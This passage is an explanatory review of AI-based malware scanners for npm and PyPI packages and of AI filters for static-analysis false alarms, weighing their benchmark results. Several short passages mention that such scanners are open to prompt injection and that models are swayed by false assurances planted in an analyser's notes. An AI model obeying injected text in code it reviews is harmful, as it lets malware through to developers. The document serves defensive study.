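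Some of the filter's misses need a different remedy because it can't look anything up. It mistook web addresses that imitated Datadog's own for the real ones. Datadog now uses an ordinary program to extract every address from the code and compare it with a prepared list of likely imitations before the filter reads the change. The program does this reliably and costs almost nothing to run.

Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) suggests using GuardDog, the company's rule-based scanner, instead of a language model for the first pass, to sort packages before a model investigates them. Rules and a model probably make less similar errors than two models would, which would help with false alarms. But if the new version does no better than the 90% recall GuardDog had in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, no agent placed behind it could exceed 90% on similar malware.

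### Packages too large to read at once

Datadog later extended BewAIre from pull requests to whole packages, which are often much larger. The filter could still read them in chunks, but the agent had to investigate code that was too long for its model to read at once. Datadog compared four ways of doing this on its collection of malicious packages. It measured end-to-end accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts multiplied by the share of scans that finished without a technical error.

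| What the agent receives | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole package, with the filter's verdict as a fallback if it doesn't fit | 94.1% |
| Chunks made with the filter's existing method | 93.7% |
| Chunks sized for the agent, with the package flagged if any chunk looks malicious | 94.9% |
| An outline of the package and a tool for opening files | 95.2% |

Datadog chose the outline, which lists the files, their sizes and where the main parts of the code are. The agent then reads only what it needs. This eliminated the technical errors and greatly reduced the amount of text that Datadog paid to process.

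All the packages in this comparison were malicious, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 100%. False alarms are the main drawback of flagging a package if any chunk looks malicious, because the risk grows with the number of chunks. If each harmless chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless package with 20 chunks would have about a 2% chance of being flagged.

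The updated system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages. Doutre and colleagues describe its false-positive rate on harmless packages as low but give no number.

The detection rate depends heavily on which malware Datadog has collected. Datadog Security Labs' *Open-Source Dataset of Malicious Software Packages* (2023) warned of selection bias, because GuardDog's rules had found most of the samples. Malware that those rules tend to miss is probably underrepresented. The collection has since grown to more than 27,000 packages, many of them nearly identical, so a scanner that recognizes one large family can score well by catching the same attack hundreds of times. For GuardDog 3.0, Datadog groups similar packages before drawing a test sample, but it has not said whether it did so for BewAIre.

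A competitor's result suggests that the collection is not especially difficult. In SafeDep's *Analysis of 5000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, a scanner combining rules, static analysis and a language model caught 96.2% of 5,576 packages from the collection. SafeDep also found that 90% of the malicious packages were smaller than 10 kilobytes, which a model can easily read in one go. Few of them would have tested how an agent handles large packages, which may be why Datadog's four approaches scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

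Datadog also has a commercial interest in these results. *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection* (Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen) presents a version for pull requests that the company offers customers as a preview. Datadog chose the test data, applied the labels and reported the scores.

### What a scan costs

Datadog estimated its costs from the sizes of the 10,000 most popular npm packages, assuming that the filter clears 95% of them and the agent investigates the rest. The median package has about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The filter costs $0.016 for a package of that size and the agent $0.17, so the average cost is about $0.025. For a package at the 90th percentile of size, with 87,000 tokens, the average cost is $0.072.

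By these estimates, running the agent on every median package would cost about seven times as much as the two-stage system. Sending 10% of packages to the agent instead of 5% would raise the cost of a median package only to about $0.033, so a filter that flags more packages is still affordable.

Even at $0.072 each, scanning a day's 30,000 releases would cost about $2,200, although a few very large packages could raise the total. Human review would probably cost more. At 20 minutes per package, reviewing the 150 daily false alarms in the correlated example would take 50 hours, compared with five hours for the 15 in the independent example.

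### Detecting node-ipc

On May 14, 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of node-ipc, an npm package that lets programs on a computer exchange data. The added code stole passwords and other credentials from developers. BewAIre detected it within five minutes, and Datadog warned its customers less than 50 minutes later.

This is better evidence than another test on old malware, because the attack was new and simpler checks would have missed it. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored node-ipc npm releases steal developer credentials through DNS queries* (2026), the malware ran when a program loaded the package, so a check limited to install scripts would not have found it. The security company Wiz reported that the attacker published the code directly to npm and that it was absent from the project's source repository, so a scanner that read only pull requests would also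 have missed it.

Socket also detected the malicious node-ipc releases quickly. Its AI scanner flagged them within about three minutes, according to *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026). Semgrep's *Not Your IPC, but node-ipc* (2026) reports that they still stayed available for about two hours. npm had not yet announced scanning before release, so fast detection protected only people whose tools acted on the warning.

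At the time, Datadog's system checked npm for updates every 10 minutes, but scanned new versions only of selected packages that the company or its customers used. Coverage may have grown since. Tafani-Dereeper and Doutre's summary of *I will find you and I will flag you*, a talk scheduled for October 2026, describes a cheap model that reads the changes in every new package release, followed by an agent. They say the system runs daily, but the summary gives no new error rates.

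Datadog's researchers still check every package that BewAIre flags as malicious and add their conclusions to its data. This helps correct false alarms, but it can't reveal malware that BewAIre missed. Datadog learns about that malware only if somebody else finds it or an attack succeeds.

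## Research tests of AI on known malicious packages

Researchers can measure how much malware a scanner misses by running it on packages already known to be malicious. In several studies from late 2025 and 2026, the best scanners caught more than 98% of the malware and raised almost no false alarms. But when researchers tested other detectors on a registry's live uploads, they usually found that most of the alarms were false.

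### Finding the harmful lines

Ryan and colleagues tested their 13 models on two tasks. The first was to determine from a file in a Python package whether the package was malicious. The second was to identify which of 47 known signs of malice a malicious package's code contained. The models did much better on the first task.

The researchers tested each model with five styles of instruction and up to three randomness settings. They scored the verdicts with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Average scores ranged from 0.40 for a small open model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most models rarely missed malware but often flagged harmless code, and precision was below 50% in about half of the configurations. Adding a few worked examples to the instructions lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.23, and one model's score went from 0 to 1 when only the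 randomness setting changed.

These scores come from a small sample. The collection has 4,070 packages, but to save money the researchers tested package verdicts on only 103 files, 10 of them malicious. Four models got every file right in at least one configuration. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that catches all 10 malicious files could still miss up to 26% of malware, and one with no false alarms on the 93 harmless files could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%. The harmless packages were also unusually short, with at most 260 lines of code.

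For the second task, the researchers used all 370 malicious packages. On average, the models named 41% of the signs that were present, and 30% of the signs they named were not there. Only 0.3% of the answers listed exactly the right signs, while 74% included some correct signs, missed others and added false ones. Many of the false signs came from ordinary code that resembles malware. For example, a model would report an attack at installation because of a standard setup file, or a malware delivery because a program downloaded something safe.

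A human reviewer has to confirm each alarm and needs to see the harmful lines to do so. *One Detector Fits All* reports that PyPI's administrators have about 20 minutes a week for false alarms, at roughly a minute each. A minute may be enough if the scanner points to the line that steals a password, but if it points to a harmless line, the reviewer has to search the whole package or may wrongly dismiss the alarm. Victims also need to know what the code did, since stolen credentials require a different response from a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

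Ryan and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the models' answers would leave an analyst with a lot of work. They recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages, but not to explain what those packages do.

### Agents and past cases

*CHASE* describes a system that tries to prevent invented findings by dividing the work among several AI agents. A supervising agent reads the code, plans the investigation and gives narrow tasks to two other agents. One decodes disguised code, and the other looks up web addresses and fetches any further code the package would download. Each agent receives only the information it needs, so a mistake by one is less likely to mislead the others. Ordinary programs handle the steps that language models often get wrong. For example, a model can miscopy a file's long digital fingerprint, so a single tool computes the fingerprint and looks it up in a malware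 database.

The researchers tested the system on 500 malicious packages and 2,500 newly published ones that they assumed were harmless. It caught 98.4% of the malware on the first attempt, and scans of the other eight malicious packages ran past a 20-minute limit. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages whose scans finished in time, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Every package that timed out received a correct verdict within three attempts. GuardDog, Datadog's rule-based scanner, caught 85% of the same malware and flagged 8% of the harmless packages.

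The system runs on small open models and needs only one graphics processor. The median package took four and a half minutes, but the processor handled ten at a time, so it averaged less than 30 seconds per package. If npm packages took as long, about ten processors could keep up with 30,000 releases a day. *CHASE* still suggests using a fast scanner for the first pass, much as BewAIre uses an inexpensive model.

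Both false alarms came from confusing insecure code with malicious code. One package read its own version number in an outdated and risky way, which is a weakness but not a sign of bad intent. A similar confusion caused the timeouts, because the supervising agent had asked for vulnerability checks on every dependency.

Three security professionals also compared the system's reports on three packages with the source code and rated the reports' reliability on a five-point scale. The two reports on malware each averaged 4.0. The report on a harmless package, which contained warnings about far-fetched dangers, averaged 3.0. Three reports are too few to prove much, but the result fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that a model can reach the right verdict and still explain it badly.

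PyGuard, a detector Guo and colleagues built for PyPI, relies on past cases instead of a team of agents. To create it, they ran four existing scanners on 18,137 packages, about half of them malicious, and collected the code that the scanners flagged, rightly or wrongly. GPT-4.1 described what each step of this code did, and three experts merged the descriptions into 327 kinds of action, such as reading a file or opening a connection. An algorithm then searched for sequences of actions typical of either malicious or harmless code, and the researchers kept 304 of these sequences.

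PyGuard converts a new package into the same kinds of action and looks for these sequences. A sequence that occurred only in malicious code or only in harmless code normally decides the verdict. Otherwise, PyGuard retrieves similar past cases, both malicious and harmless, for the model to compare. This gives the model less opportunity to invent a reason for its verdict, but it can still invent actions when it converts the code. Experts who checked 500 pieces of code found that about 5% of the listed actions were not in the code.

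In the main test, PyGuard missed 19 of 2,363 malicious packages and wrongly flagged two of 2,394 harmless ones. On newer packages, it caught 94% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of 1,001 harmless ones. It cost 2.3 cents and took 34 seconds per package on average, compared with 15.6 cents and 165 seconds for SocketAI, which questions a model over three rounds.

PyGuard's greatest advantage was on obfuscated code. Guo and colleagues obfuscated both malicious and harmless packages with the same tool. GPT-4.1 on its own flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages, apparently because it treated obfuscation as evidence of malice. PyGuard flagged 25 of them. Renaming variables or encoding text doesn't change the order in which a program performs its actions, so the known sequences still matched.

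### Shortening the code before a model reads it

Datadog found that some packages are too long for a single model call. Splitting them can separate the line that reads a password from the line that sends it away.

Taint-based slicing deals with this by following sensitive data through a program. It starts where the data enters, for example at the settings where many systems store passwords, and traces it to operations that could do harm, such as sending it over the network or running a system command. The model receives only the code along these paths.

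*Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested code slicing with a small open model. Slicing cut the average input from about 163,000 tokens to 403. The model then had 73% recall and 96% precision, compared with 56% and 87% when it read the same packages in consecutive pieces of 500 tokens. The paper reports 87% accuracy with slicing, but the recall and precision imply about 83%.

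A bigger problem is that the results cover only packages in which the tracing found a path. It found none in 44% of the malicious packages, partly because obfuscated code and code assembled at run time hide the connections. If those packages count as misses, recall falls to about 41%. Slicing therefore helps with long files but needs another tool to undo obfuscation first.

*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its program rewrites a JavaScript file before a model reads it. It first undoes common kinds of obfuscation, repeating the process because one layer can hide another. It then separates out code bundled from other projects, removes code that can't affect a sensitive operation, and shortens very long names and strings. When it can't tell what is safe to remove, it keeps the original code.

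The researchers, who work with the scanner company Socket and received its funding, tested CASHEWS on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna could read only about 70% of the files in a single call, and it missed 35% of the malware if unread files count as passed. With CASHEWS, Luna could scan every file, although it received only the three most suspicious pieces of the very largest ones. It missed 19% of the malware and raised no false alarms on the 346 harmless files. The preparation took a median of 30 seconds per file. It reduced the cost of scanning the files Luna could already read from $6.26 to $4.42, but scanning the others as well brought the total to $12.07.

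On the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them much shorter, CASHEWS raised Luna's miss rate from 7.3% to 8.0%. CASHEWS is therefore useful mainly for large files.

The same tests suggest that newer models need less help than older ones. With a single question per file and no preparation, Luna missed 7.3% of the malware in the full collection and raised almost no false alarms. A three-stage procedure based on SocketAI's missed 9.5% with the same model and cost more than ten times as much. SocketAI was designed for much weaker models that raised many false alarms. Results for GPT-4.1 and small open models may therefore understate what a simple scanner can do in late 2026.

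Shortening the code can also remove text aimed at the model. CASHEWS deletes comments and cuts long strings, and PyGuard shows the model only the code around sensitive operations. Neither study measured how much protection this gives.

### From test sets to live uploads

*One Detector Fits All* tests a conventional machine-learning classifier instead of a language model. The classifier counts features of a package, such as calls to sensitive functions. The study is still useful because it covers altered malware and long trials on live uploads.

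At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 95% of the malware in a standard collection. The researchers then obfuscated the malicious packages to evade the classifier, and the share it caught fell to 24%. After they added similar samples to its training data, the classifier caught 87% of a new set of altered packages. The added samples and the new set used the same kinds of obfuscation, so this doesn't show that the training would help against a new kind.

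The benefit was much smaller on real malware. Over 80 days, the researchers scanned 122,398 releases from PyPI. The classifier trained on altered samples caught 246 malicious releases, and the original caught 242. The retrained version found six obfuscated packages that the original missed, but it missed two others that the original found. Only about a quarter of the malware that the two versions found was obfuscated. The researchers had to limit the number of altered samples, because training on all of them reduced recall on live uploads to 41%.

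The better version caught 69% of the known malware among the live uploads, compared with 95% in the standard collection. The researchers then added these uploads to the training data and ran a second trial, which lasted 37 days and included 216 known malicious releases.

| Maximum false-positive rate | Recall | Precision | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 2% | 247 |
| 1% | 83% | 19% | 21 |
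| 0.1% | 43% | 53% | about 2 |
| 0.05% | 36% | 69% | about 1 |

At the setting that suits PyPI's administrators, which produces about two false alarms a day, the detector misses more than half of the malware. A study that reported only recall at 1% would not show this.

Earlier detectors did worse. The classifier by Ladisa and colleagues that *One Detector Fits All* builds on had a precision of 4.4% in a 10-day trial on PyPI and npm, or about 22 false alarms for every true one. Another detector, Cerebro, had a precision of roughly 95% on test data but only about 18% on live uploads.

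Microsoft found a similar gap with compiled programs, which are harder to read than packages because the source code is missing. Its Project Ire, announced in August 2025, is an agent that uses analysis tools to work out what a program does. On a public set of Windows drivers, it had 98% precision and 83% recall. Microsoft then tested it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify. Precision was still 89%, but recall fell to 26%, with a false-positive rate of 4%. These figures imply that roughly half of the difficult files were malicious. If only 1% of the files were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

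### Why balanced test sets flatter a scanner

Researchers often test on about as many malicious packages as harmless ones, because a test with a realistic mix would have to be enormous. A balanced test has far fewer harmless packages per malicious one than a registry does, so there are fewer chances for false alarms. IntelGuard's precision, 98% on its benchmark, would therefore be lower on npm.

The next table applies the precision formula to two of the published results. PyGuard's test had roughly equal numbers of harmless and malicious packages, while CHASE's had five harmless packages for each malicious one.

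| Scanner | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | At a base rate of 1% | At a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 0.08% | 99.6% | about 93% | about 55% |
| PyGuard on newer packages | 0.5% | 99.4% | about 66% | about 16% |

The two scanners look equally precise in their own tests, but at a base rate of 0.1%, one would be more than three times as precise as the other. Even CHASE's false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it is based on two false alarms. By a calculation similar to the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.25%, which would lower CHASE's precision at that base rate to about 28%.

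Which column applies depends on what a registry scans. In the 37-day trial, 0.24% of all releases were malicious. PyGuard's live trial in 2024 covered only new packages, and PyPI confirmed 219 of 8,249 as malicious, or 2.7%. Most updates to existing packages are harmless, so scanning them too lowers the base rate.

A balanced test set can also lead researchers to choose the wrong threshold. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues chose the one that gave the best trade-off between errors corrected and errors introduced on their test files, counting a miss and a false alarm equally. In a registry with hundreds of harmless packages for each malicious one, that threshold could produce far too many false alarms.

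### Other weaknesses of the tests

GuardDog's detection rate varied widely between tests. It caught 85% of the malware in CHASE's test, but 94% in PyGuard's main test and 68% of the newer malware there. In *One Detector Fits All*, it caught under 7% when the researchers held its false-positive rate to 1%. The studies may have used different versions of GuardDog, but this variation makes it risky to compare scanners tested on different data.

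One problem is that a model may have seen the test packages during training. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their model had probably read popular npm libraries and perhaps some published malware. Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this by collecting newer packages through July 2024, since their models' knowledge ended on June 1. That works only if all the malware in the set appeared after June 1.

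CHASE has a related problem, because its agents can search the web. The malicious packages in its test came from a public collection, so security companies had often already reported the addresses the packages contacted. In the paper's example, an agent looked up a download address and found that seven security vendors had flagged it. An agent investigating new malware minutes after its release would usually find no such reports, so CHASE's recall on new attacks may be lower than the 98.4% measured in the test.

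Near-duplicates can inflate recall too, as they may have in Datadog's test. Guo and colleagues found only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious packages. They used one part of their collection to find patterns and another for testing, so copies of the same attack probably ended up in both. This may be one reason recall fell from 99% in the main test to 94% on newer packages. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues reduced the problem by removing duplicates from the same attack campaign.

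The labels in these tests are sometimes wrong. In one package, the labels used by Ryan and colleagues identified a malicious command that the package's author had disabled, while a model correctly identified another command that would run. Harmless labels are less certain, since they often mean only that nobody has reported the package. If 0.24% of new uploads are malicious, about six of every 2,500 are malware. CHASE's test used 2,500 supposedly harmless packages, but probably included fewer than six malicious ones, because PyPI had probably removed most malware before the researchers collected their sample. Live trials also count malware as harmless if neither the detector nor anyone else found it, which makes the measured recall too high.

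In most of these tests, the malware does not change in response to the scanner. Guo and colleagues disguised their samples with a standard tool but did not try to defeat PyGuard in particular, and *CHASE* leaves tests against attackers who adapt to the scanner for future work. The fall in recall from 95% to 24% in *One Detector Fits All* shows how much an attacker can gain by targeting one detector. Nobody has shown that language models would lose as much recall, but they are also open to prompt injection. None of these studies measured its effect.

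## Tencent and others: using AI to dismiss false alarms from static analysis

Companies also use AI models to review the alarms that conventional static analysers raise about the companies' own code. These analysers look for bugs and vulnerabilities, not malware, and most of their alarms are false. A model that dismisses the false alarms can save developers a lot of time, but it may also dismiss real ones.

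### Why static analysers raise so many false alarms

Many analysers look for a path through a program from a source, where a problem could begin, to a sink, where it would do damage. For example, a program can crash if it uses a null pointer, which is a reference to nothing. The source is the line that makes the pointer null, and the sink is a later line that uses it.

Whether the program can follow such a path depends on every condition along the way. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and a path may run through many functions. Checking every combination would take too long in a large program, so analysers usually treat a path as possible unless they can easily rule it out. They miss fewer bugs this way, but they also report many that can't happen.

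*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores a user's input and a harmless fixed text under different labels in the same table, then uses only the harmless text in a system command. Two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, raised alarms because they didn't keep track of the labels. Combining analysers makes the problem worse. Xiong and Zhang ran four of them on 1,325 safe test programs, and 1,303 of the programs triggered an alarm from at least one analyser.

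### What false alarms cost at Tencent

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied false alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's analyser, BkCheck, scans every change to the code of its advertising business, and one scan can produce hundreds of alarms. The researchers interviewed two developers and three code reviewers. A developer examines each alarm, and a second person rechecks any that the developer considers false. Each round takes about 10 minutes.

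The researchers collected 433 alarms from September 2024 to June 2025. Of these, 105 were real bugs and 328 (76%) were false. The researchers left out many other false alarms because the records were incomplete, and with those included, more than 90% were false. At the pace reported in the interviews, reviewing the 433 alarms would take about 127 hours, including 109 hours for the false ones.

Real bugs are still far more common among these alarms than malware is among new packages, so even a mediocre filter can leave a list of mostly real bugs. The number of real bugs the filter dismisses therefore matters more.

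### Which filters worked

The 433 alarms concerned null pointers, division by zero and access beyond the end of a block of memory. Du, Feng and colleagues tested six ways of using a language model to judge the alarms, each with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. They ran every test three times and took the majority verdict. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Technique | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
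|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 24–40% | 76–94% |
| Description of the bug type | 52–65% | 54–87% |
| Worked examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 75–88% |

LLM4SA gives the model the analyser's report and hundreds of lines of surrounding code. LLM4PFA breaks the question into smaller steps and uses a logic program for the last one. LLM4PFA removed the most false alarms, but it also dismissed real bugs. With GPT-4o it removed 98% of the false alarms and dismissed 26 of the 105 real bugs, while with Claude it removed 94% and dismissed 13. Accuracy was 93% with both models, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

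LLM4PFA took 13 to 58 seconds and cost $0.0025 to $0.12 per alarm. Even at the highest price, checking all 433 alarms would cost about $52. The researchers also report that a model's written explanation reduces the time a person needs to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to about three.

The company expects 90% of real bugs to be kept. LLM4PFA kept fewer, so the researchers suggest that it replace one of the two rounds of human review, though they did not test this. Several of them had developed LLM4PFA. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the code is confidential. Most of the alarms involved short pieces of code, which probably improved the results. The functions on which every technique failed were on average 96 lines longer than the functions in the whole collection.

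### One alarm from warning to verdict

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLM4PFA in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, using as an example a false alarm that CodeQL raised in the Linux kernel. CodeQL reported that the program could crash on line 105 because that line uses the pointer tun_info, which is null on line 4.

The code between these lines makes the crash impossible. It has two yes-or-no variables, "connected" and "md", which can both be true only if a check on line 34 finds that the pointer is not null. Line 102 lets the program reach line 105 only if both are true.

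LLM4PFA judges an alarm like this by first collecting the conditions that decide whether the program can reach the dangerous line, including any that would make the program leave the function early. A language model then assumes the pointer is null and works out which values the variables in those conditions can have. If a condition depends on another function, the model can fetch that function's code.

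Next, the model translates its findings into formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. In this case, they amount to three statements:

- The pointer is null.
- If "connected" and "md" are both true, the pointer is not null.
- "Connected" and "md" are both true.

These statements contradict each other, so no path leads to the crash and LLM4PFA can dismiss the alarm. If Z3 finds no contradiction, LLM4PFA checks the next function on the path. It keeps the alarm if it reaches the end of the path without finding a contradiction.

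Z3 reliably finds contradictions in the statements it is given, but the model writes those statements. If the model misreads line 34, Z3's proof can be valid and still not hold for the program. In a test on open-source software, LLM4PFA dismissed 3 of 45 real bugs, a smaller share than at Tencent.

### ZeroFalse and QASecClaw

Two other filters, ZeroFalse and QASecClaw, look for security vulnerabilities in Java programs. Researchers tested both on a public benchmark of 2,740 small programs from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Of these, 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 only look vulnerable.

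*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used Semgrep to raise alarms and the model Qwen 3.5 Plus to review them in batches of 15 files. The review reduced false positives from 560 to 64. It also dismissed 40 (3.1%) of the 1,273 vulnerabilities that Semgrep had found, which lowered recall from 90.0% to 87.1%. If a model call failed or returned an unusable answer, QASecClaw kept all the alarms in that batch.

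The average loss is small because most of it fell on one category. In the paper's breakdown, 33 of the 40 lost vulnerabilities were trust-boundary violations, in which a program treats outside data as if it were trusted. The filter dismissed nearly half of the 68 that Semgrep had found. Whether data should be trusted often depends on how the whole application is meant to work, which is hard to tell from one file.

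*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more information with each CodeQL alarm, adding the path that the data takes through the program, the code along that path, and 10 to 20 rules about the type of vulnerability. The researchers tested ten models on the OWASP benchmark and on 58 alarms from seven real projects.

The two systems' best F1 scores on the benchmark measure different things. ZeroFalse's 0.912 is for identifying false alarms, and QASecClaw's 0.909 is for finding vulnerabilities. On the real projects, ZeroFalse with GPT-5 had a recall of 91%, meaning it dismissed 32 of 35 false alarms.

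ZeroFalse with GPT-5 also kept all 23 real vulnerabilities in those projects, but with so few cases, the true share it would wrongly dismiss could still be as high as 12%. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, dismissed 33 of the 35 false alarms and five of the real vulnerabilities. The false alarms were also not very varied, since 29 of them came from two projects.

### Benchmarks and company code

Each program in the OWASP benchmark is short and largely self-contained, with at most one planted vulnerability. Many of the safe programs use the same few tricks, such as a calculation whose result never changes. In a company's code, the evidence that an alarm is false may be spread over many files or depend on settings missing from the model's input.

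Success on the benchmark does not always carry over to real projects. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ZeroFalse had an F1 of 0.910 on the benchmark but only 0.372 on the real projects. It dismissed no real vulnerabilities there, but it dismissed only eight of the 35 false alarms, too few to be useful.

The benchmark also has a higher share of real alarms than Tencent. On the benchmark, 69% of Semgrep's alarms were real before filtering and 95% after QASecClaw reviewed them. If only 10% had been real at the start, roughly the share at Tencent, then with the same error rates about 49% of the remaining alarms would be real. Reviewers would still benefit, but much less than the benchmark suggests.

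Outsiders usually can't inspect company data. They can inspect alarms from open-source projects, but someone has to label these by hand, so the samples are small. Xiong and Zhang labelled 50 alarms from real Java projects and tested several AI agents on them. An agent using GPT-5 identified the most false alarms, at 93%, but their percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged. The same agent software with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 68% of the false alarms and dismissed two of 19 real vulnerabilities.

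### Real bugs that nobody sees again

The main objection to these filters is that they can hide bugs the analyser has already found. A false alarm that the filter keeps takes a few minutes to review, but nobody normally looks at a real alarm that it dismisses, so the developers don't fix the bug or learn that the filter made a mistake. Datadog's malware scanner has the same weakness, since its agent never checks what the first filter clears.

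A filter that removes most false alarms can also dismiss many real bugs. On the OWASP benchmark, the best agent tested by Xiong and Zhang reduced the share of safe programs with an alarm from 98.3% to 6.3%. On the vulnerable programs, the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411, or 22%. It missed only about 1% of SQL injection flaws, which expose databases to attack, but 77% of weak encryption cases and 85% of weak hashing cases. It sometimes treated alarms about weak encryption and hashing as advice on good practice instead of reports of vulnerabilities.

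Human review does not always catch such mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android audio driver that both an earlier AI filter and human reviewers had missed. The code appeared to limit a number to 16, but a negative number could pass the check and later become a large positive one. Anyone who read only the nearby lines could have given a convincing reason to dismiss the alarm.

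### How models treat an analyser's claims

An analyser can also wrongly report that dangerous code is safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models notice either kind of mistake. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and collected 16,572 verdicts from eleven model configurations.

Liu and Gao varied the analyser's notes while keeping the code the same. In some audits, the model received no notes or true notes. In others, it received a false assurance that the vulnerable version had a safety check, or a false alarm that the repaired version lacked it. For the main comparison, they used true notes about the same operations as the false ones, so only the truth of the notes differed.

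Showing a model all the true notes raised its accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat detected from 75% with true notes to 64%, and two other models lost 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

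Deepseek-chat's answers fit this explanation. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. It could therefore recognise most false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked.

Before testing seven more models, the researchers predicted in writing that false assurances would sway verdicts more than false alarms. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms backfired, moving them six points away from "vulnerable". The difference was about 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

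This is partly good news for alarm filters, because models seem to check alarms more carefully than assurances. But a filter's worst mistake is to reject a true alarm, and in the separate verification, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings. This suggests that the model rejected alarms too readily in general, although not all of those warnings pointed to a vulnerability and this part of the study used only one model.

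The danger is greater in systems that also give the model an analyser's guarantees, such as a statement that a path is impossible. Rewording the guarantees as claims to verify helped in a first test, but the benefit was smaller and no longer statistically significant on new functions. Verifying each claim in a separate call and showing the model which had failed worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false guarantees from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by six points, which could be due to chance.

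### Ways to catch wrong dismissals

A company could have people review a random sample of the dismissed alarms, though none of these studies tested this as a safeguard. At Tencent, 4–7% of the alarms that LLM4PFA dismissed were real. If the share were 5%, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one real bug, so even a small audit could reveal a poor filter. But it would miss most of the real bugs. If the filter had dismissed 1,000 alarms, 50 of them real, the sample would include about three of those 50.

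Sampling the dismissed alarms in each category separately would help when the real ones are concentrated in a few categories. QASecClaw dismissed 59 alarms about trust boundaries, and 33 of them were real. A sample of five would have had about a 98% chance of including a real one. A company could also let the filter dismiss only the kinds of alarm it handles well. Xiong and Zhang advise against fully automatic dismissal, especially in the categories where their agent lost the most real alarms.

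Requiring the model to give a reason helps only if somebody checks the reason. None of the studies compared the same filter with and without this requirement. The closest was a test by Li and colleagues on 200 alarms from Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. They told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to base its decisions on code it had inspected, and it still dismissed 18 of the real bugs. Telling it to be especially careful not to miss real bugs reduced that number to 11.

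Li and colleagues' own system, EVIDENT, has a stricter requirement. The model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code, and a conventional analyser examines that program in detail. EVIDENT dismisses the alarm only if the analyser can rule out the error. It also checks for signs that the model has made the error impossible by mistake, for example by allowing too narrow a range of inputs. The table compares EVIDENT with Codex and BugLens, an earlier AI filter, all using GPT-5.5.

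| Filter | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Alarms left to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 66 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 |

EVIDENT also dismissed no real bugs with three other models, though it dismissed fewer false alarms. When the researchers let GPT-5.5 make the final decision after seeing the analyser's results, it dismissed four real bugs and slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT.

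The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had developed EVIDENT's checks on the same 200 alarms, using a different model. Even without that problem, losing zero out of 40 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 7%. EVIDENT also leaves 39 more alarms to review than BugLens. At 10 minutes each, they would add 6.5 hours to a first round of review, but EVIDENT keeps 14 real bugs that BugLens would have hidden.

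## Project Glasswing and curl: vulnerability reports that people must check

Tencent's developers review alarms about their own company's code, but when an outsider scans an open-source project with an AI model, the reports go to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers and may not have asked for them. The maintainers can't safely ignore any report, because it might describe a serious vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, have published a detailed record of dealing with such reports. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which sends reports to maintainers, has the same problem because it finds flaws much faster than people can check or fix them.

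### The end of curl's bug bounty

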